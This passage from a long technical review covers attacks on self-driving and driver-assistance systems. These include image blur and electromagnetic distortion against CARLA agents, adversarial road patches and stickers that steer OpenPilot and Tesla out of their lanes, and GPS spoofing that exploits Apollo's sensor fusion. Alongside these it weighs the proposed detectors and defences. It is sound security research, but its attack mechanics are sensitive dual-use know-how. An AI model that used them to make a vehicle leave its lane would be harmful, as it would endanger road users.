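Interfuser drove only about 100 metres. By the same arithmetic, both of its collisions were with fixed objects. It spent 45% of its driving outside its lane, and its mean lateral deviation was 5.13 metres, wider than an ordinary lane. This is a clear system-level lane departure, which the attacker caused without trying to.

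The lane departures almost disappeared when only every fourth frame was blurred. Mean lateral deviation was 0.13 metres for Transfuser and 0.10 for Interfuser, slightly less than without any interference. Transfuser still had three collisions in that run and Interfuser had one. Three clear frames out of four are presumably enough to follow a lane, since the car moves very little between clear frames.

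Across the study, collisions were far more common than lane departures. The infraction records show driving outside the lane in three of the 36 disturbed runs: the two with continuous blur and one in which Transfuser encountered ghost objects. Transfuser hit something in 14 of its 18 disturbed runs and Interfuser in 10.

Distortion may harm road detection less than object detection. Liao and colleagues measured both tasks on street photographs. On clear-weather images, severe electromagnetic distortion cut the YOLOP model's score from 0.755 to 0.255 for detecting traffic objects, but only from 0.913 to 0.807 for marking the drivable area. YOLOP is not a driving agent, and it has no LiDAR to compensate for distorted images.

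Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, offer an explanation for why the LiDAR may not prevent the collisions. They argue that networks such as Transfuser and Interfuser combine camera and LiDAR features according to their content, without checking whether each sensor is working properly. Damage to part of an image can then spread through the combined picture of the surroundings.

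### Similar driving scores for very different outcomes

Three runs in the table have scores between 0.1 and 1.5. In two of them, the cars crashed repeatedly or left the lane. In the third, Transfuser under strong electromagnetic distortion covered 0.263% of the route, about 3 metres, and committed no infractions, so its penalty factor stayed at 1.0. Its score is low only because it hardly moved, and is twice that of the Transfuser run with eleven collisions.

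The position data make it harder to call that third run a forced stop. The car's mean lateral deviation was 1.04 metres, about 20 centimetres more than a car of ordinary width has to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. In the caption to their lane-deviation plots, Sahu and colleagues write that the car went outside the lane in this run and that an obstacle eventually blocked it. Yet their infraction record lists no driving outside the lane and no collision. The caption and the record could both be right if the record depends on the position of the car's centre rather than its edges.

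One of TransFuser's rules also suggests that an obstacle blocked the car. Agents that learn by imitation may never start again after stopping, because in their training data a stationary car usually stays stationary. *TransFuser* therefore includes a rule that makes the car creep forward after 55 seconds at a standstill, unless the LiDAR detects something just ahead. If Sahu and colleagues left this rule in place, a car on a clear road should have moved off again. It was probably standing in front of something, slightly out of its lane, so the run combines a lane departure with a stop.

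Scores near 70 are just as ambiguous. Transfuser scored 69.9 under medium electromagnetic distortion because it drove cleanly but too slowly and ran out of time. Interfuser scored 70.0 with ghost objects because it finished the route but ran a red light. An attacker who wanted to delay the car would count only the Transfuser result as a success, while one who wanted a crash at the next junction would prefer the Interfuser result.

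### One route and, apparently, one run

Sahu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their results seem to come from single runs. For example, Transfuser's penalty under weak electromagnetic distortion was 0.1296, which is exactly 0.6⁴, the penalty for four collisions with vehicles. An average over several runs would rarely equal such a value exactly. They acknowledge that CARLA has some randomness, and that one slightly different command can change how the surrounding traffic behaves for the rest of the run.

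*TransFuser* gives an idea of how large this variation is. The same trained model, tested three times on all 36 routes with no interference, had average driving scores of 59, 44 and 45. The score for a single route would vary more. In the paper's main results, Transfuser had an average driving score of 47.3 and collided with other vehicles 2.45 times per kilometre, which would mean almost three such collisions on a 1,130-metre route without any attacker. The average overstates the risk on a typical route, because many of the collisions happen while merging on busy multi-lane roads. Even so, Transfuser's perfect undisturbed run makes it look better than it is, and one to three collisions in a disturbed run are weak evidence of an attack's effect.

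Without interference, Interfuser completed only 74.24% of the route before time ran out, but it finished the route in 16 of its 18 disturbed runs. In three of those 16, all with electromagnetic distortion, it scored a perfect 100. Sahu and colleagues attribute the poor baseline to slow driving and unnecessary stops. The interference may have hidden some of the objects Interfuser would have stopped for, or the single baseline run may have been unlucky. Repeating the baseline would have helped show which.

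More interference did not reliably do more harm either. Strong electromagnetic distortion left Transfuser with a score of 0.26 when it affected every frame, 100 when it affected every fourth and 21.6 when it affected every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the strips cover something important. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) gives the example of distortion obscuring a red traffic light. Their explanation is plausible, but chance differences in traffic would produce the same irregular pattern.

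They also write that ghost objects do more damage as the pixel bound rises. Their tables contain six pairs of runs that differ only in the bound. Raising the bound from 4 to 8 lowered the score in three pairs and left it unchanged in two. In the sixth, Transfuser with every fourth frame disturbed, the score rose from 1.13 to 21.6. They also report no control with random pixel noise of the same size, like the noise patch that Wong and colleagues used, so the ghost objects themselves may not have caused the damage.

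The blur results are much more reliable. Both agents' scores fell steadily as blurred frames became more frequent, from 36 to 18 to 0.13 for Transfuser and from 70 to 26 to 1.47 for Interfuser. Interfuser's five-metre deviation is also far larger than any in the undisturbed runs. Continuous blur at the unknown strength Sahu and colleagues used probably disables these two agents. Stronger agents might cope better. Jaeger and colleagues later reached average scores of 69 to 73 on Longest6 with improved versions of Transfuser, but nobody has reported the same tests on those versions.

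### Interfuser's safety controller

Over the 18 disturbed runs, Transfuser averaged a score of 35 and Interfuser 57, although Interfuser had a lower baseline. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's higher score to its safety controller, which predicts where nearby objects are going, works out how far the car can safely travel and sets the speed accordingly. The controller also stops the car for a stop sign or any light that isn't green.

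Shao and colleagues had tested Interfuser with and without the controller, on another set of CARLA routes and with no attacker. Removing the controller lowered the driving score from 51.6 to 43.9 and made Interfuser run five times as many red lights per kilometre, but raised route completion from 88.9% to 96.3%. The lower route completion with the controller matches the cautious, slow driving in the baseline run.

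It is less certain that the controller explains the resistance to interference. Wong and colleagues showed that GPS rules had protected TCP by repeating attacks with those rules switched off, but Sahu and colleagues did not repeat any attack with the controller switched off. The agents also differ in other ways. For instance, Interfuser was trained on about 3 million frames and Transfuser on 228,000. The controller also depends on an object map that the network computes partly from the disturbed images, so it can't slow down for a pedestrian missing from that map.

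The penalties suggest that this happened. They can be explained only if the car hit a pedestrian in four of Interfuser's disturbed runs and one of Transfuser's. These are again single runs, so they don't show that Interfuser is more dangerous to people, but its higher average score isn't evidence that it is less dangerous. Continuous blur also affected the steering, which follows the waypoints without the controller's supervision, so the controller can't keep the car in its lane.

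### A detector with a perfect score

Sahu and colleagues also built AD², a detector for disturbed frames that runs alongside the agent and needs no access to the agent's internals. It takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views and checks for mismatches in the areas where neighbouring views overlap and for abrupt changes over time. It then classifies the current images as normal, blurred, electromagnetically distorted or containing ghost objects.

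The detector was trained on 11,210 examples from one Longest6 route and tested on 4,450 from another. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly. CyberDet, an existing detector about twenty times larger, reached 98.1% accuracy.

The training and test sets contained the same three kinds of disturbance, made with the same methods, so we can't tell from the perfect score how the detector would handle a fourth kind. Another comparison is discouraging, because two methods that look for unusual images without learning what the attacks look like caught every blurred example but none with ghost objects.

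False alarms also matter, because the detector would run many times a second. It raised none on 1,780 normal examples, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 600, which would mean two false alarms a minute at 20 checks a second. Rain, glare or a dirty lens could increase the rate.

The attacker in these tests also knew nothing about the detector. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that evading the detector would take very precise sound or radio signals, which background noise makes difficult. Their argument does not cover ghost objects, because someone who can already edit the digital images could adjust them until a copy of the detector accepts them.

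Detection also leaves open what the car should do next. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt or a backup controller, but they did not connect the detector to an agent and drive with it. A halt may well be the best response to blur that would otherwise send the car off the road. But it would also let an attacker easily force a stop, using any interference that the detector recognises.

Other researchers have proposed gentler responses. *Banshee* (2026), a paper on sound attacks against stabilised tracking cameras, suggests comparing the camera's apparent motion with other motion estimates and limiting how fast the camera mount can turn if they disagree. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes a CARLA agent that rejects surprising frames and keeps driving. It drove more steadily than the unprotected version under noise, glare and partly covered images. Researchers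 are also developing detectors for electromagnetic interference alone, as in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026).

Tao and colleagues trained a network to estimate how reliable each region of the camera and LiDAR data is and to give damaged regions less weight before it plans a path, so that it can keep using the undamaged parts. On the Longest6 benchmark, it drove better than comparable agents when the camera, the LiDAR or both were faulty. The faults were simulated malfunctions such as motion blur, colour shifts and mud on the lens. An attacker could instead search for damage that the network wrongly rates as reliable.

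## Road markings and patches that pull a lane-centring system out of its lane

Many ordinary cars already have automated lane centring, which steers the car within its lane while the driver watches the road. It usually finds the lane with a front camera and has no GPS rule like the ones that kept TCP and NEAT on course. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked the lane centring in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many car models by mounting a dashcam. They mainly used version 0.7.0, from December 2019, so their success rates are for software that is almost seven years old. Their definition of a successful attack, which is still useful, requires the car to reach the edge of its lane before an average driver could take back the steering wheel.

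### 0.735 metres within 2.5 seconds

A car in the middle of its lane has (L − C)/2 to spare on each side, where L is the width of the lane and C the width of the car. Sato and colleagues took C from a Toyota RAV4, which is 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors, and L from American design guidelines, which give 3.6 metres for a highway lane and 2.7 metres for a narrow local one:

$$\frac{3.6 - 2.13}{2} = 0.735 \text{ m} \qquad\qquad \frac{2.7 - 2.13}{2} = 0.285 \text{ m}$$

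At these distances, a mirror reaches the lane line while the tyres are still inside the lane, because C includes the mirrors. An attack that only just meets the local-road standard therefore causes a mild lane departure, though it could still be dangerous next to an oncoming truck.

The 2.5-second reaction time comes from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. British guidance uses 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest figure to avoid overstating their results. The figure is for braking rather than steering, but they argue that a driver who has handed over the steering is in much the same position as one whose foot is off the brake. They also cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. Because 2.5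 seconds is an average, some drivers will react faster.

The time limit applies to driver assistance because a Level 2 system relies on the driver to correct its mistakes. In a driverless car, a lane departure would matter just as much after ten seconds as after one, so a smaller steering error could be enough if it lasted longer. The car's own checks would have to catch the error. Sato and colleagues note that Level 4 cars commonly carry LiDAR and detailed maps, either of which could reveal that the detected lane lines are wrong. However, the detected lines can also disagree with the map in normal driving, when the car estimates its position incorrectly, so a strict check would raise false alarms. An attack on a driverless car would have to succeed before these checks could correct the steering.

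### What the attacker has to know

Sato and colleagues assume an attacker who knows more than the one in Wong and colleagues' study and has white-box access to the complete lane-centring system, including the steps that turn detected lane lines into steering. An attacker could get this access by buying or renting the same model of car and reverse engineering it or, for OpenPilot, by reading the public code.

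The attacker also needs a motion model, equations that predict where the car will go at a given speed and steering angle. The study's model requires only figures that manufacturers publish, such as the wheelbase and steering ratio. The attacker must also have a camera recording from one undisturbed drive along the chosen road, and assumes that the victim will drive at the speed limit with no other car close ahead.

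An attacker may not need to know exactly which version of a lane-detection model a car uses. When Sato and colleagues designed patches against one of three OpenPilot models and tested them on the other two, the patches worked 63% of the time on average. But all three models came from the same developer, so this is weak evidence that patches would transfer to Tesla's or General Motors' systems. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) compared four types of lane detection and found that standard accuracy scores did not reflect how well each type withstood attacks in driving.

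### Why one deceived frame is not enough

OpenPilot's network detects lane lines 20 times a second. A controller then calculates the steering angle that would keep the car on its desired path, and other software adjusts the steering towards that angle 100 times a second, by at most 0.25° each time. Five of these steps fit between two camera frames, so a single frame that fools the network can change the steering by at most 1.25°, even if the controller outputs 90°. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph this moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives.

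The attack can work in under a second because the changes in steering angle accumulate. Deceiving the system for twenty frames in a row can turn the steering by up to 25°, and the car moves sideways faster with each frame. If every frame instead added only 0.3 millimetres of drift, the car would need 2,450 frames, or about two minutes, to drift 0.735 metres.

The car's steering response to each frame also changes what the camera captures next. Once the car has turned slightly left, the camera captures road further to the left, and the patch appears at a different position and angle, so a pattern that works on the first frame may fail on the tenth. The recording of an undisturbed drive does not contain these later views, and driving a real car over the patch after every small change would be impractical because the optimisation takes thousands of steps.

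Sato and colleagues calculated the missing views instead. They converted each recorded frame into a view from above, added the patch and ran the lane-centring software on the result. They then used the motion model to calculate the car's new position, shifted and rotated the next frame to match, and repeated the process. This slightly distorted the edges of the frames, but lane detection uses only a central area, which stayed intact.

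The researchers compared their method with a common alternative that makes a pattern robust by optimising it for random shifts and viewing angles in a single frame. With a patch 36 metres long, their method succeeded in every scenario and the alternative in half. With a 12-metre patch, their method succeeded in 66% of scenarios and the alternative in none.

### Bending the desired path

Earlier attacks on end-to-end models based their loss on the steering angle, but OpenPilot's network does not output one. OpenPilot calculates the angle with model predictive control, which plans a series of steering commands that follow the desired path within the car's physical limits. This calculation gives no usable gradient, which makes the steering angle hard to use in the attack loss.

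The lane-bending objective replaces the steering angle with the slope of the desired path. Leaving out a term that penalises conspicuous patterns, it is:

$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{d \in D_t} \nabla \rho_t(d)$$

Here ρ_t(d) is the sideways position of the path at distance d ahead of the car in frame t, and ∇ρ_t(d) is its slope. D_t is the set of points along the path, and T is the number of frames. A path straight ahead has a slope of zero everywhere. A path that drifts steadily 1 metre to the left over 20 metres has a slope of 0.05, so the slopes at 20 points spaced a metre apart add up to 1. To push the car left, the optimisation maximises the sum of the slopes over all the frames.

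The path can safely replace the steering angle only if the steering follows the path, which it did not in TCP. Sato and colleagues largely avoid this problem by running the real controller in their simulated drive. Their optimisation ends only when the simulated car, not just its desired path, has moved far enough.

### Four tests, none with a real car on a real patch

| Test | Patch | Vehicle | Result |
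|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded roads | Added to the images by software | Motion model | Left the lane in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios |
| Miniature road | Printed at 1:12 scale | None (camera on a tripod) | Steering command of 24.5° to the left |
| Driving simulator | Placed in the simulated scene | Simulated | Collision rate of 100% |
| Toyota Camry | None (recorded effects injected) | Real | Collision in all 10 trials |

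Sato and colleagues used 40 ten-second recordings of driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They tried to pull the car left and right in each, making 80 scenarios, and tested three levels of pattern visibility. The faintest pattern succeeded in 78 scenarios, taking 0.903 seconds on average when it worked. The two more visible patterns succeeded in all 80, in just under 0.89 seconds on average. At 65 mph, a car covers about 26 metres in 0.9 seconds, compared with 73 metres in the 2.5 seconds allowed to the driver.

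In this test, Sato and colleagues used the same motion model to help prepare the patches and to determine whether they succeeded. That could have favoured the attack, so they repeated the test with errors added to the car's movement. Even when the car was typically a metre from its expected position, at least 95% of the attacks succeeded.

The patches were 5.4 metres wide, more than a highway lane, and 24 to 36 metres long, with the real lane lines redrawn on top. To find out whether drivers would be suspicious, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people images from the driver's seat and asked when they would take over. Fewer than 25% said they would take over before the most visible pattern took effect. For the two fainter patterns, the share who would have taken over at 2.5 seconds before the lane departure was below 15%, about the same as for a plain repair patch. The study probably understates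 how cautious drivers are, because it excluded anyone who would have taken over on the undisturbed road and used still images of a single road.

The miniature-road experiment tested whether the pattern still works when printed. With OpenPilot's camera unit pointed at a paper road with a printed patch, the software commanded 24.5° of steering to the left, close to the 23.4° that the optimisation had predicted. Without the patch, it commanded 0.9° to the right. The command stayed above 20° under 12 lighting conditions. The brightest was 1,210 lux, which corresponds to a cloudy midday, and bright sunlight is about 90 times stronger. The lack of a test in sunlight matters because Wong and colleagues' patches failed against TCP until the researchers corrected them for simulated daylight.

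Sato and colleagues connected an older version of OpenPilot, 0.6.6, to the driving simulator LGSVL. On a simulated highway at 65 mph, the car hit a concrete barrier to its left after 0.97 seconds on average. On a local road at 45 mph, it hit an oncoming truck after 1.36 seconds. It did so from all 18 starting positions, some almost at the edge of the lane. The patch in this test was 70 metres long, roughly twice the length of the longest patches on the recorded roads. The simulation had no driver and no automatic emergency braking.

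### Ten collisions with cardboard boxes

The trials with the Toyota Camry tested whether common safety features would prevent the crash. Sato and colleagues placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane on a quiet dead-end road and drove at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage. They altered the software to replace the network's live output with a sequence recorded during a simulated attack at the same speed, and put no patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the recorded attack and in none of the ten without it.

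The lane departure warning never sounded, because it depended on the same lane detection as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The Camry's emergency braking never engaged, which Sato and colleagues attribute to cautious settings that prevent needless stops. Boxes at the roadside may also be harder for such a system to handle than the back of a car.

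These trials are good evidence about everything after lane detection, including the steering limits and a real car's response, but they don't show that a patch would deceive a moving camera. The injected sequence also kept pushing the Camry off course however it moved, whereas a real patch would have looked different if the car had moved differently from the simulated one. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the whole chain at once, for safety reasons and because they had no private test track. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which other attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of its targets but had no effect on the complete driving system, and it calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

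### A defence based on uncertainty

Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, ran the patch attack in a simulator and found that the confidence OpenPilot's network outputs for both lane lines dropped sharply before the car began to drift. OpenPilot's planner calculates the desired path as a confidence-weighted average of the left line, the right line and a path that the network predicts separately. As confidence in the lines fell, the planner made the problem worse by giving more weight to the predicted path, which the patch had also bent to the left.

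Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, turned the drop in confidence into a defence. When confidence falls below a threshold, their system estimates how wrong each point on the detected lines could be:

$$\sigma_{total}^2 = \sigma_{model}^2 + \sigma_{data}^2$$

The data term is the noise that the network predicts for each point. To calculate the model term, the system processes the same image 20 times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the outputs differ. It then moves each lane line inwards by the combined uncertainty, σ_total. If the network places the left line 1.8 metres from the car with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, the planner treats the line as 1.3 metres away. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the drivable space narrows to a triangle ahead of the car. The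 patch bends this triangle much less than it bends the original path. The system also reuses the most confident of the last seven frames and brakes hard.

In a closed-loop simulation at 20 metres per second (45 mph), patches pushed the original OpenPilot 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways. With the defence, they pushed it 0.1 to 0.4 metres, 55% to 91% less. In a separate test on recorded highway images, the defence reduced the deviation by about 67%. The car's speed was fixed in that test, so braking cannot explain the improvement.

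This is a much better result than Sato and colleagues got from five simpler defences, such as compressing or blurring the image. At settings that did not harm normal driving, 99% to 100% of their attacks still succeeded. The remaining deviations in Jiao and colleagues' simulation are all within the 0.735 metres available on a highway, but the largest would exceed the 0.285 metres available on a narrow local road.

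Like the safe halt that Sahu and colleagues suggest, the hard braking would let an attacker cause a forced stop or a rear-end collision just by lowering the network's confidence. Jiao and colleagues also did not test patches designed to defeat the defence. An attacker with the white-box access that Sato and colleagues assume would know about the defence and could look for patterns that bend the path while keeping confidence high. The reported reductions therefore apply to an attacker who has not adapted to the defence.

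### Stickers on the road in front of a Tesla

Before Sato and colleagues' study, Tencent Keen Security Lab had already used stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot enter the oncoming lane (*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, 2019). CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reports that three stickers were placed over existing road markings, whereas Sato and colleagues say that part of the road had no lane lines.

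Real lane lines probably make a car much less likely to follow false markings. Sato and colleagues drew false white lines on roads that already had real ones, choosing the best position for each scenario. Within an area 12 metres long, this worked against OpenPilot in only 2.5% of scenarios, whereas the Tesla followed Tencent's stickers, which covered less than 5 metres. The two systems differ, but the comparison suggests that the Tesla followed the stickers because it had little else to follow.

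Tesla replied that the test was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. The 2.5-second limit directly tests that argument. Tencent Keen Security Lab's statement gives neither a distance nor a time for the lane change, so the lab's test does not show whether a driver could have reacted.

*Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from a team that included Tencent researchers, explains how to find such markings systematically. The team worked with a Model S running 2018 software. They call their setting black-box because the attacker starts with no knowledge of the lane-detection network. But they reverse engineered the car's software until they could feed in altered camera images and read out the lanes it detected. Their attacker therefore has unlimited black-box queries to the network, on a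 car the attacker owns.

The researchers used a search procedure that did not need a gradient. It tested markings in the digital image and scored each one on how visible it was to a person and how clearly the network detected a lane. They then put the best markings on a real road, and the car followed the false lane in auto-steer mode.

Jing and colleagues conclude that the network was too sensitive. It detected a lane from faint marks that a driver would hardly notice, perhaps because it also has to detect worn paint. In OpenPilot, by contrast, the network placed the existing lane in the wrong position. Making a network less sensitive might prevent false lanes, but could also make it miss real ones. The Tesla tests used physical markings and a real car together, which the Camry trials did not, so they are stronger evidence that such attacks can work outside a simulator. They do not show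 whether current Tesla software has the same weakness.

### A newer OpenPilot with a simulated driver

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated OpenPilot again, using version 0.9.7, and added a driver and emergency braking, which Sato and colleagues' simulations had lacked. The car drove at 50 mph towards slower traffic in six scenarios. The simulated driver steered back to the lane centre 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning or after the car came within half a metre of a line. The researchers ran tests with emergency braking switched off, with braking that relied on the deceived camera model, and with braking that used an independent sensor.

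In simulation, OpenPilot was highly vulnerable, and attacks on the steering remained hard to counter. Highly alert drivers prevented notably more accidents than average drivers did. Emergency braking with its own sensor could also help against sideways accidents, although the Camry's system had failed to do so. Basic safety features and human drivers sometimes did better than a machine-learning defence in these scenarios. The safety features could also interfere with each other. For example, the simulated driver responds to a collision warning by braking without changing the steering, which does not bring a drifting car back into its lane.

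This simulation also contained no patch; Chen and colleagues changed the network's output directly, by amounts taken from earlier studies. They note that only some patches cause output errors that lead to unsafe driving. Their results show what would happen if a patch caused errors in version 0.9.7 as large as those patches had caused in older versions, but not whether a patch can cause errors that large.

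The steering attacks altered the curvature that the network requests, which determines how sharply the car turns. If the detected lane lines stayed correct, the lane departure warning would have kept working, whereas in the Camry the attack silenced it. The simulated driver may therefore have had more warning than a real driver would get from a patch that also shifts the detected lines.

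## False GPS signals that move a car off its road

The attacks on lane centring made the software misplace the lane lines. A driverless car can also leave its lane when it detects every line correctly but miscalculates its position on the map. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) caused such errors with false GPS signals, an attack they call FusionRipper.

The study's main target was the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, the system behind a Chinese robotaxi service. Apollo drives by comparing its estimated position with a detailed map of the lanes, which requires an estimate accurate to centimetres. Its perception software only detects obstacles. When the study appeared, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate cameras, so it did not check its estimated position against the lane lines in view. Rules like those that kept TCP and NEAT in their lanes in CARLA would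 not help either, because they rely on the GPS position being correct.

### How fusion weighs GPS against LiDAR

Apollo estimates the car's position from three sources. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation 200 times a second, which lets the software update its last estimate. Matching LiDAR scans to a stored map gives a position five times a second, and GPS gives one every second. GPS becomes less reliable when signals bounce off buildings, LiDAR matching becomes less reliable in rain or where the map is out of date, and inertial errors add up over time.

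A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, keeps an uncertainty for its own estimate and for each reading. It then moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. In one dimension, this is a weighted average:

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-K)\times\text{old estimate} + K\times\text{reading}, \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the old estimate, and R is the variance of the reading. The filter also rejects a reading as an outlier if the squared distance between the reading and the estimate, divided by P + R, exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841.

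Many researchers expected this design to defeat GPS spoofing. The filter would reject a large false offset and give little weight to a small one, and five LiDAR readings would correct the error before the next GPS reading arrived.

That works as long as the filter's own estimate is precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPS has a typical error of 10 centimetres:

| Typical error of the filter's estimate | Weight of GPS (K) | Largest false offset accepted | Resulting shift |
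|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.2 | 22 cm | 4 cm |
| 30 cm | 0.9 | 62 cm | 56 cm |

After the 56-centimetre shift, the filter rates its new estimate as precise because it has just accepted a reading it rates as precise. If LiDAR's typical error is then 30 centimetres, the next LiDAR reading gets a weight of only 0.09 and corrects about 5 centimetres of the shift. Once the estimate is more than 62 centimetres from the true position, the filter rejects the correct LiDAR reading as an outlier. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. GPS is then the only position source the filter accepts, and the error can keep growing.

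One study searched exhaustively for the false GPS positions that would cause the largest errors in a car's estimated position within ten-second windows. In a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 centimetres. In a real 257-second recording from Sunnyvale, California, sensor fusion kept the error below the study's threshold for a successful attack in 76% of windows, but the error exceeded 2 metres in 14%.

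The take-over effect was more common when the filter's estimate or the LiDAR position was uncertain, with moderate correlations of 0.42 and 0.44. The reported p-values imply about 200 windows from those 257 seconds. Neighbouring windows must therefore have shared most of their data, which makes the statistical evidence weaker than the p-values suggest.

### Why the car moves the opposite way

Suppose the car is in the middle of its lane, but the filter places it 1 metre to the left. The controller steers right until the estimated position is back in the middle. By then the real car is 1 metre to the right of the middle. To push a car left, into oncoming traffic, an attacker has to shift the GPS position to the right.

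Shen and colleagues define two goals. In an off-road attack, the side of the car reaches the outer edge of the road shoulder. In a wrong-way attack, the whole car is in the neighbouring lane to its left. With lane width L, car width C and shoulder width S, the required lateral deviations are:

$$\text{off-road: } \frac{L-C}{2}+S \qquad\qquad \text{wrong-way: } \frac{L+C}{2}$$

| Lateral deviation | Local road | Highway |
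|---|---|---|
| Touching the lane line | 0.295 m | 0.745 m |
| Off-road | 0.895 m | 1.945 m |
| Wrong-way | 2.405 m | 2.855 m |

Sato and colleagues counted an attack on lane centring as a success when the car reached the lane line, so these distances are more demanding. But the attacker has two minutes in the main FusionRipper results, compared with 2.5 seconds in the lane-centring study, because a driverless car has nobody to take over.

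### What the attacker must know and observe

The attacker has black-box access to the localisation software and does not need to know how its filter works or how uncertain its position estimate is. The researchers had Apollo's filter only as a compiled program. The attacker cannot query the filter, but can watch the car move sideways in its lane, which reveals how far the estimate has shifted.

The attacker needs to know the victim's true position in real time and the position of the lane centre. In Shen and colleagues' scenario, the attacker follows in another self-driving car and measures the distance to the victim with LiDAR. They put the combined position error at about 6 centimetres. Errors of that size lowered the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point in their tests. With errors three times as large, the success rate fell to 84.3% for off-road attacks and 74.2% for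 wrong-way attacks. They did not test the tracking on a real road.

A car of the same model helps the attacker choose the attack's settings in advance, because the best settings vary. The attacker does not need the car to learn the filter's internals.

The most demanding assumption may be that the attacker can control the position the victim's receiver reports, with false readings that look about as precise as genuine ones. Researchers had already spoofed phones, drones, yachts and a Tesla, and one investigation found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016. These cases show that GPS spoofing is practical, but not that anyone can control a moving car's reported position to within a few centimetres.

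### Success rates on six recorded drives

In FusionRipper, the attacker first applies a small, steady false GPS offset and watches the car. If the car drifts as far as a lane line, the filter is probably in a period when it is vulnerable to false GPS, and the attacker quickly enlarges the offset. On the Apollo recording, the two-stage attack caused an off-road deviation from 98.0% of starting moments. Either stage alone succeeded at most 14.1% of the time, and random false positions 3.7%.

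The main evaluation used six real sensor recordings, one from Apollo and five from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset. When attacks could last up to two minutes, off-road attacks succeeded from at least 97% of starting moments in every recording, and wrong-way attacks from at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average.

These rates use the best settings for each recording, which the researchers found afterward by trying every combination. The best settings were different for all six recordings. In a more realistic test, they chose the settings using four KAIST recordings and applied them to the fifth, which gave average success rates of 84.2% and 80.7%. They estimate that a real attacker would need about 42 trips of 90 seconds in cars of the victim's model to find such settings.

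The KAIST recordings lacked the map that Apollo needs for LiDAR matching, so Shen and colleagues gave the filter the true positions as its LiDAR readings, all with the same moderate uncertainty. They argue that this makes the attack harder, which seems right. But it also means poor LiDAR readings cannot explain the attack's successes on those five recordings. Noise in the GPS and inertial readings, or the car's own movement, must also create weak periods.

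### From recordings to a simulator

For all six recordings, the researchers measured only the error in the filter's output and assumed the real car would move equally far in the opposite direction. They checked this assumption in two ways.

For the Apollo recording, the researchers calculated how each steering correction would change the car's LiDAR position and inertial readings, and fed the changed values back to the filter. With this feedback, 97.0% of off-road attacks and 93.9% of wrong-way attacks succeeded, compared with 98.0% and 97.0% without it. The calculation left out tyre grip and changes in the raw laser scans, so it only partly simulated how steering affects later sensor readings.

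The researchers also tested the complete Apollo system in a closed loop in the LGSVL simulator, with one attack to the left and one to the right. The car left its path and hit a road barrier or a traffic sign. These two tests show that the attack can succeed against the whole system in simulation, but they don't give a success rate, and the LiDAR noise that the attack partly depends on was artificial. The researchers did not try the attack on a real car because of the cost and the law on GPS transmissions.

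Apollo's was the only production-grade filter the researchers could obtain. Their attack also succeeded 100% of the time against two filters designed for general robotics, but random false positions worked at least 72.5% of the time. Both of these filters were too inaccurate for driving even without an attack, so the results are weak evidence about other companies' cars.

### Acceleration and speed as weak points

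Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Ghost Navigator* that acceleration and high-speed cruising both affect how vulnerable the filter is, whereas Shen's group had found no significant link between inertial readings and the take-over effect. Acceleration matters partly because, as the filter carries its estimate forward while the car accelerates, an error in estimated orientation produces an error in estimated velocity.

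Timing the attack to the car's motion raised the off-road success rate from 59.5% to 82% and the wrong-way rate from 45.5% to 73.5%. The time needed for an off-road attack also became more predictable, at 16.6 ± 3.6 seconds, compared with 20.2 ± 12.3 seconds for FusionRipper. The starting rates are far below those Shen's group reported, which suggests that the test conditions were harder, so only the improvement is informative.

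Their attacker must track the victim's speed and heading but does not need a car that follows it throughout. They evaluated the attack on their own simulated filter, Apollo's filter and an open-source one called Shenlan, and they also report trials on real vehicles. They state that Apollo used the same fusion software from version 2.0 to version 10.0, so the weakness that Shen's group found remained after the 2020 release.

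*Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation Against GPS Spoofing* (2025) presents another attack that passes the filter's outlier test and drives the car off the road.

Fusion can also help when LiDAR readings are false and GPS is correct. In *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), an attack on LiDAR matching shifted a car's estimated position by about half a metre, and GPS gradually corrected the estimate after the car left the affected area.

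### Checking the position against the lane lines

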